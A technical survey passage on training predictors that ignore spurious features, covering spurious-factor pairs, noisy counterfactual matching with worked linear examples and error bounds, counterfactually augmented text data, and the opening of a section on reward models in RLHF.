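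Few experiments test shifts that change label frequencies, because Veitch and colleagues, Makar and D'Amour, and Tan and colleagues all held those frequencies fixed. Jiang and Veitch tested their method on four photograph collections with unequal label frequencies. Before adaptation, it beat ordinary training by 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points on two collections and did about as well on the other two.

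Unlabelled data can help even when the relation between the invariant part and the label has changed, as in the example of technical reviews. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) uses an effect of the label that behaves the same way in every environment. For example, if helpful technical reviews average 10 comments and unhelpful ones 4, whatever the product, and technical reviews on a new site average 5.56, then the share that are helpful must be (5.56 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 26 percent. The method requires a stable effect of this kind whose average differs between the labels. On simulated data and measurements from a light tunnel, a physical test rig with controllable conditions, it outperformed the standard and invariance-based methods in the paper's comparison.

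## Training on pairs that differ only in the spurious factor

An analyst who has spurious-factor pairs does not need to infer from a dataset how a predictor would respond to a change in Z. For each pair (x, x′), the analyst can add a penalty to the training objective:

(f(x) − f(x′))².

This is Kumar and colleagues' penalty with T = 0, so it is zero only if the model makes the same prediction for both versions. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) introduced an early method of this kind, counterfactual logit pairing, which swaps words that name demographic groups and trains a text classifier to give both versions similar scores.

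As Veitch and colleagues point out, this approach enforces the definition of invariance directly, so it avoids the gap between independence and invariance. For instance, the predictor that copies C₁ when Z = 1 and C₂ when Z = 0 has a conditional penalty of zero, but its prediction changes within every pair in which C₁ and C₂ differ. The pair penalty does not involve the label or the frequency of Z, so it is the same for causal-direction and anticausal problems, with confounding or selection, and the analyst does not have to choose between a marginal and a conditional penalty.

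A common alternative is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds x′ to the training data with the label of x. This weakens the association between Y and Z, but depending on Z may still reduce a model's error. In the earlier example with two measurements, Y − Z + noise and Y + Z + noise, the model gives more weight to the less noisy one, so its prediction depends on Z. In a spurious-factor pair, the two measurements change by equal amounts in opposite directions. A linear model with zero pair penalty must therefore weight them equally, which cancels Z.

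### What someone still has to know

The pair penalty works only if the edit does not change the causes of the label. For example, changing "black power" to "white power" in a comment can make the comment toxic, so a good toxicity classifier should not score the two versions alike.

Ordinary data cannot always show which features are safe to edit. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, illustrate this with the graph z₁ → Y → z₂, where z₁ is a cause of the label Y and z₂ is an effect. Suppose that z₁ predicts the label equally well everywhere, but the relation between the label and z₂ changes across settings. If Y is a fair coin and each feature matches it in 80 percent of examples, swapping the names z₁ and z₂ leaves every probability in the data unchanged, so no amount of this data could show which feature is stable. *An Investigation of the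 (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes the same point about a linear model with normally distributed features.

A single pair that differs only in z₂ would identify the unstable feature, but whoever makes the pair has to know which feature to change. Bai and colleagues compare making such pairs to labelling. Few people could write a rule that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, but almost anyone can label them. Similarly, someone who could not draw a causal graph may still be able to make two images that should get the same label.

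An expert who can name the irrelevant feature can create pairs by editing it, for example by replacing the background of a photograph. Someone who cannot name it may still know that the choice between two similar microscopes should not affect a diagnosis, and can image the same specimens with both. In the pooled X-ray problem, scanning the same patients at two hospitals would give pairs without anyone having to identify which pixels reveal the hospital.

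### Noisy counterfactual matching

Bai and colleagues developed noisy counterfactual matching (NCM) and proved how many pairs it needs in a linear model. They assume that hidden features produce the input and the label in the same way in every domain, such as every hospital. The only features that may arise differently across domains are those that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly. These differences can be arbitrarily large.

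The predictor with the lowest worst-case loss across domains cannot depend on a non-ancestor, because in some domain that feature could take whichever value makes the dependence most harmful. The predictor must therefore give the same prediction for two inputs that differ only in non-ancestors.

This argument requires the assumption that a domain can give non-ancestors any value, which is too strong for many anticausal problems. In the earlier anticausal example, the core feature C is an effect of the label, so it is not an ancestor of it, but its relation to the label never changes. NCM would still keep C, because it removes only the features that differ within pairs.

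For a linear predictor with weights θ, the score is θ·x. If δ = x − x′ is the difference between the two versions, they receive the same score exactly when

θ·δ = 0.

Each pair therefore imposes one linear equation on the weights.

### A three-feature example

Suppose a linear model scores chest X-rays as θ₁a + θ₂b + θ₃c, where a is the opacity of the lungs, b is the brightness of the image and c is the size of a printed marker. Only opacity has a stable relation to disease, because brightness and marker size depend on the scanner. Suppose also that we have three pairs of scans.

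| Pair | Measurements (a, b, c) | Difference δ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, scanners A and B | (4, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | θ₂ = 0 |
| Patient 2, scanners A and B | (1, 5, 0) and (1, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | θ₂ = 0 |
| Patient 1, scanners A and C | (4, 3, 0) and (4, 4, 3) | (0, −1, −3) | θ₂ + 3θ₃ = 0 |

Training on patient 1's scans from scanners A and B removes brightness from the model by setting θ₂ to zero. The model can still use the marker, so if a new hospital prints a marker of size 5, every score shifts by 5θ₃. Adding patient 2's scans from the same two scanners gives the same equation. Patient 1's scan from scanner C differs in both brightness and marker size, but since θ₂ is already zero, adding it forces θ₃ to be zero too. Two independent pairs therefore remove both spurious features, although neither pair changes only the marker.

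Real pairs are noisy. Suppose each patient breathes slightly differently for the two scans, so the A–B differences are (0.1, 2, 0) and (−0.1, 2, 0). Requiring equal predictions within each pair then forces both θ₁ and θ₂ to be zero, and the model loses the one feature it should keep.

NCM avoids this by finding the main directions in which the pairs differ, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It returns perpendicular directions and a size for each, called a singular value. For the two noisy pairs and the A–C pair, the results are:

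| Direction | Singular value |
|---|---|
| brightness and marker size rise together | 3.46 |
| brightness rises as marker size falls | 2.45 |
| opacity | 0.14 |

The analyst chooses a rank r, and NCM removes the r largest directions from every input before ordinary training. In this example, r = 2 removes brightness and marker size but keeps opacity. With r = 1, the model could still use the difference between brightness and marker size. With r = 3, it would have nothing left to use and would give every patient the same score.

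### The error bound

Let m be the number of spurious dimensions, and let s be the smaller of r and m. For logistic regression, Bai and colleagues prove that

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ × √(λ₁D² + λₛ₊₁).

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The values λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how far the new domain shifts inputs along each spurious direction. D is the distance between the space spanned by the main directions found from the pairs and the corresponding true space.

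The proof compares each test input with the version of it that would have occurred in a training domain. Both versions have the same label because they differ only in non-ancestors of the label. Their logistic losses differ by at most the absolute difference in their scores, |θ·(x − x′)|. The directions that NCM removed contribute nothing to that difference, so the extra loss comes only from the part of the shift that NCM missed. A similar bound holds for linear regression, with twice the training loss and a squared version of the second term.

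If the rank r is too small, the model can still use a spurious direction, so the bound's λₛ₊₁ term is positive. If r is too large, that term is zero, but the model loses useful directions and its training loss rises. Setting r = 0 gives ordinary training, whose bound grows with the square root of λ₁. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that ordinary training will fail.

If the noiseless differences would span all the spurious dimensions, noise affects the bound through

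D ≤ 2‖ε‖ / (σₛ − σₛ₊₁),

where ‖ε‖ is the largest singular value of the noise and the σ values are those of the noiseless differences. This holds when ‖ε‖ is less than about 0.29 times the gap σₛ − σₛ₊₁. In the X-ray example with r = 2, ‖ε‖ is 0.14 and the gap is 2.45, so D is at most 0.12. Small errors therefore do little harm if the pairs differ substantially in every spurious direction.

With m independent noiseless pairs and r = m, both error terms are zero, so the test loss equals the training loss. A linear predictor's loss is therefore stable when there are as many independent pairs as spurious dimensions.

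Nonlinear predictors need a stronger condition, because a model could ignore brightness over the range covered by the pairs and respond to it elsewhere. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) requires a set of edits that can turn any input into any other input with the same causal feature in a finite number of steps. A predictor whose output does not change at any step must then depend on the causal feature alone. If the orientation of an image is spurious, for instance, a one-degree rotation is enough, because repeating it produces every other whole-degree rotation. The paper proves that with such a set, labelled data from a single domain suffice.

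### Experiments with matched pairs

Bai and colleagues first tested NCM on synthetic data with 100 dimensions, 20 of them spurious. With 20 noiseless pairs, NCM was as accurate as a model trained on the test domain. Low noise made little difference, but accuracy fell at the two highest noise levels. With 100 pairs, test accuracy rose and then fell as r increased, with a peak near r = 20 when noise was low. When noise was heavy, a slightly larger r worked better.

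They then trained linear classifiers on features from CLIP, a pretrained image model whose weights they left unchanged. For Colored MNIST they used 256 pairs. For Waterbirds they made 240 pairs by giving 184 land birds and 56 waterbirds new backgrounds. They chose all settings using data like the training data. The Waterbirds figures are for the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

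| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| IRM | 11.8% | 70.7% |
| Group DRO | 12.7% | 68.4% |
| LISA, which blends pairs of training examples | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| MatchDG, an earlier matching method, with the same kind of pairs | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| NCM with random pairs | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| NCM with nearest neighbours as pairs | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| NCM with counterfactual pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |

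On Colored MNIST, NCM came close to the 73 percent achieved by a model trained on the test domain, but LISA did equally well without counterfactual pairs. On Waterbirds, NCM did best but beat ordinary training by only 3.1 points. The rows with random and nearest-neighbour pairs show that poor pairs can be much worse than none, because the differences between two unrelated birds include the features that identify each bird.

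The number of pairs needed can be much larger than the number of spurious factors a person would count. A person would count colour as one factor, but it may affect many of CLIP's features. On Colored MNIST, the model still relied on colour with 32 pairs, but 128 or 256 were enough.

The linear theory does not cover neural networks trained in full, but pairs helped there too. When Bai and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on Waterbirds, the 240 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 76.7 to 87.2 percent. Giving more weight to rare groups achieved 85.6 percent without pairs, and combining the two achieved 90.0. These figures are the best over 300 passes through the data, which probably overstates the accuracy of every method. In another test, pairs of digits at 0 and 45 degrees raised accuracy on digits rotated by 90 degrees from 60.5 to 83.3 percent, so the benefit extended beyond the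 range of angles in the pairs.

### How generated pairs fail

Few datasets contain natural pairs, so people often ask annotators or generative models to write or draw the missing version. Whoever edits a review to change its sentiment has to guess how the reviewer felt. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that always making the most likely guess can leave gaps. In its example, 90 percent of reviewers are straightforward and 10 percent are sarcastic, and each group likes half of the products.

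| Reviewer | Tone if they like the product | Tone if they dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive | negative |
| Sarcastic | neutral | positive |

A positive review has a 90 percent chance of coming from someone who liked the product. An editor who assumes the reviewer liked it will write a negative version as the counterfactual. But if the reviewer disliked the product and was being sarcastic, the counterfactual review is neutral. An invariant predictor must give the positive, negative and neutral versions the same score, and the editor's pair covers only the positive and negative ones.

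If the training data include neutral reviews, editing those reviews would close the gap, since only sarcastic reviewers who like a product write them. But neutral reviews make up only 5 percent of all reviews, so a small dataset may lack them for some kinds of content. Mouli and colleagues also describe a linear causal model in which a gap remains even after the editor edits every possible input. They propose generating versions for every likely context, for example by suggesting different contexts to annotators.

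Generators can also learn the association that the pairs are meant to remove. If nearly all green digits in a dataset are 3s, a model that learns to turn red digits green may also make them look more like 3s. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, tested several generators on three sets of handwritten digits. The colour or texture matched the digit in 95 percent of training images but was unrelated to it in the test images.

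| Training data | One colour | Two colours | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% |
| With edits of the spurious factors by CycleGAN | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| With repeated copies of the exceptions | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| With new images from a diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% |

CycleGAN, which learns to translate images from one group into another, made the classifier less accurate on all three sets. The diffusion model did much better, but Reddy and colleagues trained it only on images in which the usual association did not hold. It also generated images of a chosen digit instead of editing the colour of an existing image, so its success is not evidence that training on spurious-factor pairs works. A different type of generator trained on the same images did worse than no augmentation, which suggests that image quality also matters.

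Although CycleGAN's edits were sometimes harmful, they raised accuracy at detecting smiles from 80.9 to 82.4 percent on photographs of faces in which smiling was associated with gender. But training only on the exceptions to this association gave 88.5 percent, slightly more than the diffusion model's 87.4.

Edits may also change more than Z and its effects, or fail to change some of those effects. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) compared three ways of editing chest X-rays. They assumed that age affects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and that both affect lung volume. One generator changed only the chosen variable, another also changed whatever correlated with it, and a third changed only the variable and its assumed effects.

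When the researchers added or removed an effusion, the generator that followed correlations changed the patient's apparent age by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.8 for the causal one. When they changed the patient's age, the generator that held everything else fixed failed to make the expected changes to the lungs. The causal generator did well in both cases but was imprecise. Changing lung volume should not affect the effusion, but the causal generator altered it about 30 percent of the time. In a separate test on coloured digits, the researchers reversed the assumed causal arrows, and the causal generator then did only as well as the worse of the other two.

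The same researchers trained effusion classifiers on data in which sex predicted the disease, then added generated images to balance the groups. When 95 percent of the men were healthy and 95 percent of the women were ill, the causal edits raised the classifier's score from 81.8 to 84.3, on a scale where 50 is chance. When all the men were healthy and all the women were ill, the score rose only from 50.3 to 52.7. As with waterbirds that always appear over water, such data contain no examples that separate sex from disease, so useful pairs would have to come from outside the dataset.

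One safeguard is to check each edit before using it. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a teacher, either a person or an automated procedure, judges whether an edit changed the causal feature of an image. The method adds edited images whose causal feature is unchanged to the training data with their original labels, and discards the rest. The teacher must recognise the causal feature, so this step again depends on causal knowledge.

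### When the counterfactual is ambiguous

Checking an edit requires knowing what the correct counterfactual looks like. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) points out that keeping every other feature fixed can be wrong. A younger version of an old person with grey hair, for example, should not always keep the grey hair, because age affects hair colour. The paper also proves that observational data and a correct causal graph do not in general determine the counterfactual image. Different causal models can share a graph and fit the same data, yet imply different counterfactual images of the same person.

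For social categories, the counterfactual may be unclear. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court wants to predict, and ask what it would mean for him to be White. He might have been born to White parents, or his parents might have been born to White parents. His family might have lived in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one. Anthis and Veitch say no field has an established answer.

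Different answers produce different pairs, which train different predictors. If the White version of Bob grew up in another neighbourhood, training on the pair penalises any use of the neighbourhood, but if he grew up in the same one, the predictor can still use it. More data or a better generator would not settle which version is right, so whoever makes the pairs should state which changes they include. This is much less of a problem for scans of one patient on two machines, because everyone can agree on what changed.

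### What makes pairs sufficient

Even perfect pairs only rule out predictors, so choosing among the rest requires labelled examples. In the three-feature example, two pairs force θ₂ and θ₃ to be zero but leave θ₁ free. A model with θ₁ = 0 satisfies every pair but gives everyone the same score. A model with the sign of θ₁ reversed also satisfies every pair, but it ranks healthy patients above sick ones.

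Pairs and labelled examples together determine the intended predictor under these assumptions:

- **The edits leave the causes of the label alone.** Otherwise, the penalty forces the model to ignore something that it should use.
- **The pairs cover everything that may shift.** Any feature whose relation to the label could change in use must differ within some of the pairs.
- **Each pair differs only in Z and its effects.** Any errors must be small compared with the intended differences, and someone must have settled what the counterfactual means.
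- **The pairs are diverse enough.** A linear model needs as many independent pairs as there are spurious dimensions. A nonlinear model needs edits that connect all inputs with the same invariant part, or some other reason to expect it to generalise beyond the pairs.
- **The labelled examples show how the label depends on the invariant part.** They must cover the inputs that the predictor will meet, and the relation must stay the same there.
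- **Training finds the best predictor that satisfies the pairs.** The model must be able to represent it, and the loss must have a single best solution, as squared error and cross-entropy do when the best prediction is the average label given the invariant part.

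## Training on edits that change the label

A label-flipping edit is a minimal change to an example that changes its correct label. It is meant to show a model which features to use, whereas spurious-factor pairs show it which to ignore. Suppose an annotator turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one and changes nothing else. The word "horror" now appears once with each label, so it no longer helps predict sentiment, and the annotator never had to identify genre as a spurious factor. Many papers use the term "counterfactual data augmentation" for both kinds of data, even though spurious-factor pairs keep the label the same.

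### The first edited datasets

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to revise a text so that a different label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For sentiment, the workers revised IMDb film reviews. Some replaced adjectives or added sarcastic quotation marks, and one changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. For natural language inference, workers revised the premise and hypothesis of each SNLI pair separately, once for each of the two other labels, which produced four new versions of the pair.

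The table shows the accuracy of two sentiment classifiers on original and revised test reviews. One is a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear model that weighs individual words, and the other is BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
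| Both sets together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Both associations disappeared when the training data included the revisions.

A model may do well on revised reviews partly because it has learned how these workers edit, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. BERT trained on both original and revised reviews scored 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, 82.9 on tweets and 89.4 on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0, 79.3 and 85.3 when trained on the same number of reviews, all original.

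On the inference task, training with edits raised accuracy on revised premises to 64.6 percent, from 44.6 percent with the same number of unedited pairs. Training on all 500,000 original pairs gave only 54.3 percent. But the edits reduced accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 77.8 to 73.5 percent.

### A causal account of why edits help

A year later, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) used small linear models to explain these results. Each model has a label y, a feature x₁ that the editor changes (such as opinion words), and a feature x₂ that the editor leaves alone (such as genre words).

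In the causal version, x₁ affects the label, and a hidden common cause makes x₁ and x₂ correlated. If the model measures x₁ perfectly, linear regression gives x₂ no weight, because x₁ blocks the path from x₂ to the label. If the measurement is noisy, x₂ helps to estimate x₁, so it gets some weight. For example, if every coefficient and variance is 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 without measurement noise, but 0.6 and 0.2 with noise of variance 1. The researchers argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, which has an effect similar to noise. Editing x₁ resembles an intervention on it, which cuts its link to the hidden cause. This leaves x₂ unrelated to the label, so it gets no weight even if the measurement is noisy.

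In the anticausal version, the reviewer's opinion is the label and causes x₁, while a hidden cause links that opinion to another attribute that produces x₂. Because x₁ does not fully reveal the opinion, x₂ is useful even without measurement noise. With the same unit values, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125. The edit resembles an intervention on the label, because the editor tries to write the review that would have existed if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion and nothing else had changed. This edit also removes the association between x₂ and the label.

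The same edits therefore suit both causal directions, whereas the choice between a marginal and a conditional penalty depends on the direction. If labels are binary and an editor revises every example to flip its label, each value of the spurious factor appears equally often with both labels. This has the same effect as balancing the data, but nobody has to record the factor.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the account by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the edited words correspond to x₁, replacing them should make the model rely on spurious features and do especially badly on reviews from other sites, while replacing the remaining words should improve its performance on those reviews.

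| Words scrambled in training | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that editors changed | about −11 points | −28.7 points | −18.4 points | −31.4 points |
| All other words | about −10 points | +1.5 points | −16.1 points | −13.6 points |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Scrambling the other words also lowered BERT's performance on Yelp, though less than scrambling the edited words did. This result supports only the weaker claim that the edited words matter more for performance on other datasets.

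### Complete and incomplete edits in a linear model

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, however, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that edited examples improved accuracy on new data no more than a similar number of unedited ones.

Nitish Joshi and He He proposed an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis says the two children are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. A simple word-based model trained on these two examples would use only the verb, since every other word appears with both labels. It would miss the contradiction created by changing "two" to "three" instead.

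They formalised this in an anticausal model. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust features x_r, whose relation to the label is stable, have average Yμ_r. The spurious features x_s have average Yμ_s in training, but this relation may change. All features also have independent noise. Least-squares regression chooses the weights w that solve

Cov(x, x) w = Cov(x, Y).

In unedited data, Cov(x_r, Y) = μ_r and Cov(x_s, Y) = μ_s, so nothing tells the model which features are robust. Now suppose an editor takes each example, moves its robust features to the average for the opposite label by adding −2Yμ_r, leaves x_s alone and reverses the label. When we combine the original and edited examples:

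1. Among originals with label 1, x_s averages μ_s. Edited examples with label 1 used to have label −1, so their x_s averages −μ_s. The two halves cancel, and Cov(x_s, Y) = 0.
2. The covariance between x_r and x_s is μ_rμ_sᵀ among the originals and −μ_rμ_sᵀ among the edits, so it also cancels.
3. The robust features match the new label in both halves, so Cov(x_r, Y) is still μ_r.
4. The equations for the two sets of features therefore separate, and the solution is w = [Σ_r⁻¹μ_r, 0], where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the robust features.

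These are the weights of the best linear predictor that ignores x_s, so complete edits recover the invariant predictor.

Suppose instead that the robust features form two groups, x_r1 and x_r2, and the editor changes only x_r1. Steps 1 and 2 now apply to x_r2 as they do to x_s, so the weights become [Σ_r1⁻¹μ_r1, 0, 0] and the model discards x_r2 along with the spurious features. Mixing in more unedited data cannot restore x_r2 without also restoring x_s. If edits make up a quarter of the data instead of half, both keep half of their original covariance with the label.

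### Proposition 1 and its threshold

Proposition 1 of Joshi and He compares incomplete edits with no edits at all. It assumes that every feature has noise of variance 1, that μ_r and μ_s have length 1, and that x_s is pure noise in the test data. The loss is the average squared difference between a model's score and the invariant predictor's score. Let a = ‖μ_r1‖², the share of the robust signal that the editor changes. The proposition states that incomplete edits give a higher loss than ordinary training if

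a < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

However, the proof contains an error, and the correct threshold is 0.5. One step sets the covariance between x_r1 and x_r2 to zero, although both vary with the label. With that covariance included, the loss after incomplete edits is (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)). Ordinary training has a loss of 1/6, so the two losses are equal at a = 0.5.

| Share of robust signal edited, a | Loss by the published formula | Corrected loss | Accuracy on the test data |
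|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.431 | 0.269 | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.212 | 0.088 | 79.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 82.9% |
| No edits (ordinary training) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |

The accuracies confirm the lower threshold. At a = 0.5, incomplete edits are twice as bad as ordinary training according to the published formula, but the two models are equally accurate. At 0.9, the edits are better than ordinary training under both formulas, and accuracy is close to the invariant predictor's 84.1 percent. The qualitative conclusion still holds, since edits that cover less than half of the robust signal make the model less accurate on this test distribution than ordinary training does.

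The comparison also depends on how much the spurious features shift. If their relation to the label reverses, the ordinary model's accuracy falls to 50 percent. The model trained on incomplete edits ignores x_s, so it keeps the accuracy shown in the table and does better for every a above zero.

### Training on one type of edit and testing on others

To look for the same effect in real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits from the original dataset into types, such as replacing single words or inserting new ones. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 unedited examples and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited examples. Each result is an average over five training runs.

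| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

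Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it by more than 7 points on word replacements and by 14 on negation. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because this broad category overlaps with the others.

Some of the harm depended on the sample. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples, training on word replacements beat the baseline on every type of edit. Training on insertions still reduced accuracy on word replacements, from 75.1 to 71.1 percent, and on negation, from 66.8 to 57.8 percent. With a larger training set of 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edits, most of these differences were small.

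The second dataset was BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each training set had 9,427 examples, including 683 edits of one type. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6 to 72.9 percent but lowered it on word replacements from 65.8 to 63.2 percent. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit. Training on one type of edit can therefore hurt performance on others, but does not always.

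With the number of SNLI examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the researchers included more types of edit. But collecting more edits did not add variety quickly enough, and above about 2,000 examples, unedited data gave better MultiNLI results. The effect of edits also depended on the model. They left BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI almost unchanged, at 60.2 percent compared with 59.7 without them, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0 percent. A better pretrained model may already use robust features that the editors missed.

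### How edits can add spurious correlations

When editors habitually make the same kind of change to produce a given label, they create a new spurious correlation. Kaushik and colleagues found that "no" was among the words workers inserted most often when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. Joshi and He found that editing increased the share of contradictions among examples with negated hypotheses. They tested models on MultiNLI examples that contained negation but were not contradictions. Models trained on edited data were 55.7 percent accurate, compared with 63.3 percent for models trained on unedited data. On artificial examples with an irrelevant negation added, the figures were 49.6 and 57.5 percent.

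The edits also strengthened word-overlap bias, the tendency for a hypothesis to be entailed when most of its words appear in the premise. The share of entailments rose among examples with more than 90 percent overlap. The effect on the models is harder to judge, because models trained with and without the edits both scored below 10 percent on a test where overlap is misleading.

### Edits written by language models

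These studies used human editors and, by current standards, small models. Machine-written edits could offer more variety at lower cost. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt, used a language model to make larger changes than a minimal edit allows. In some settings, the resulting sentiment classifiers outperformed ones trained on human edits. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding machine-written edits equal to 4 percent of the IMDb data improved accuracy on all the outside datasets, but adding 85 percent began to reduce it.

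More recent work can avoid the negation problem by editing the premise instead of the hypothesis. Christopher Román Jaimes, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, selected SNLI examples with telltale phrases in the hypothesis, such as "nobody is". The language model gpt-5-mini then rewrote each premise to change the label, and automated judges had to approve each edit unanimously. Because the hypothesis stays the same, each phrase appears as often with the new label as with the old one.

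Román Jaimes trained a small classifier on these pairs together with a changing sample of ordinary SNLI examples. It labelled both versions correctly in 81.0 percent of test pairs, up from 63.5 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary examples fell by only 1 point. But the test pairs came from the same editing process, so they would not reveal new patterns that the editing introduced into the premises. One published edit creates a contradiction by adding "alone" to the premise, and Kaushik and colleagues list the same word among their human editors' common insertions for that purpose. If a generator often adds "alone" to create contradictions, the word becomes a cue for that label.

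Language models also make edits that fail to change the label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three open models to edit examples in six languages so that a classifier's prediction would change. On the inference task, only 34 to 51 percent of the edits changed the prediction. The models often only added a negation, which frequently failed to produce the intended label. On a topic-classification task, most edits changed the prediction, but many left the true topic the same, so training on them with the new label would teach the model errors.

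When Wang and colleagues added the edits to training data in all six languages, accuracy on the inference task rose in English, from 72.2 percent to between 73.5 and 74.6 percent, but fell in Swahili, from 59.0 percent to between 55.2 and 57.7 percent. The models trained on edits also had more training data than the baseline, which may explain the gains in English. Stronger language models would probably write more accurate edits.

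Accurate edits can still be narrow. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models' behaviour, points out that people and language models both make minimal changes when they edit. Machine edits therefore match human ones well, but they did poorly when the benchmark compared them with counterfactuals from a known causal process. Some methods also limit variety by design. For the inference task, *SALAD* (2025) generates edits only between entailment and contradiction and leaves out the neutral label.

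Wider variety seems to reduce the problem, but these studies do not show that language models remove it. Neither Román Jaimes nor Wang and colleagues trained on some types of edit and tested on others, which is the experiment that exposed the weakness of human edits. There is also little evidence about large models, because few researchers have fine-tuned them on counterfactual data (*COFFEQA*, 2026).

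### What the edits must cover

Label-flipping edits identify the intended predictor only if together they change every feature it should use. They must also leave the spurious factors unchanged, and the new labels must be correct. In the linear model, a single edit that changes all the robust features at once meets the first requirement exactly, but few minimal edits to real text change them all.

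Varying which feature the edits change is a good substitute. Suppose there are two equally informative robust features, and half of the edits change one while half change the other. The model then uses both, and its accuracy is 83.4 percent when the spurious feature is noise, compared with 76.0 percent if every edit changed the same feature and 84.1 percent for the invariant predictor. The model falls slightly short of the invariant predictor because it gives the spurious feature a small negative weight. It does this because, in the edited examples, the two robust features disagree with each other and the spurious feature still points to the old label.

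Spurious-factor pairs, by contrast, must cover everything the predictor should ignore. If they miss a spurious feature, the model can keep using it, whereas if label-flipping edits miss a robust feature, the model may stop using it. Whoever makes label-flipping edits must also know all the important ways to reverse the label. Even complete label-flipping edits only remove the association between the label and the spurious factor Z. As the earlier example with two noisy measurements showed, the model may still depend on Z, but a penalty on spurious-factor pairs would prevent this. The two kinds of data therefore complement each other, and some methods for training reward models use both.

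## Reward models: fixing the intended objective

A reward model predicts which of a language model's responses to a prompt people would prefer, by assigning each response a number called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward model's predictions become the language model's objective, so spurious features do more harm than in an ordinary classifier. A classifier that relies on length makes mistakes on inputs of unusual length, but a reward model that does so trains the language model to write long responses, so the mistakes become typical. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies even a slight length bias in the preference data.

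A flawed reward model can make a language model less accurate as well as wordier. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with several reward models. With one of them, an earlier design called InfoRM, the predicted rewards and the share of correct answers diverged sharply. Accuracy on familiar kinds of problem fell from 66.9 percent before reinforcement learning to 48.0 percent after it, and many solutions lacked a final answer in the required format.

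Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let r(p, a) be the reward for response a to prompt p. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(p, a) − r(p, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

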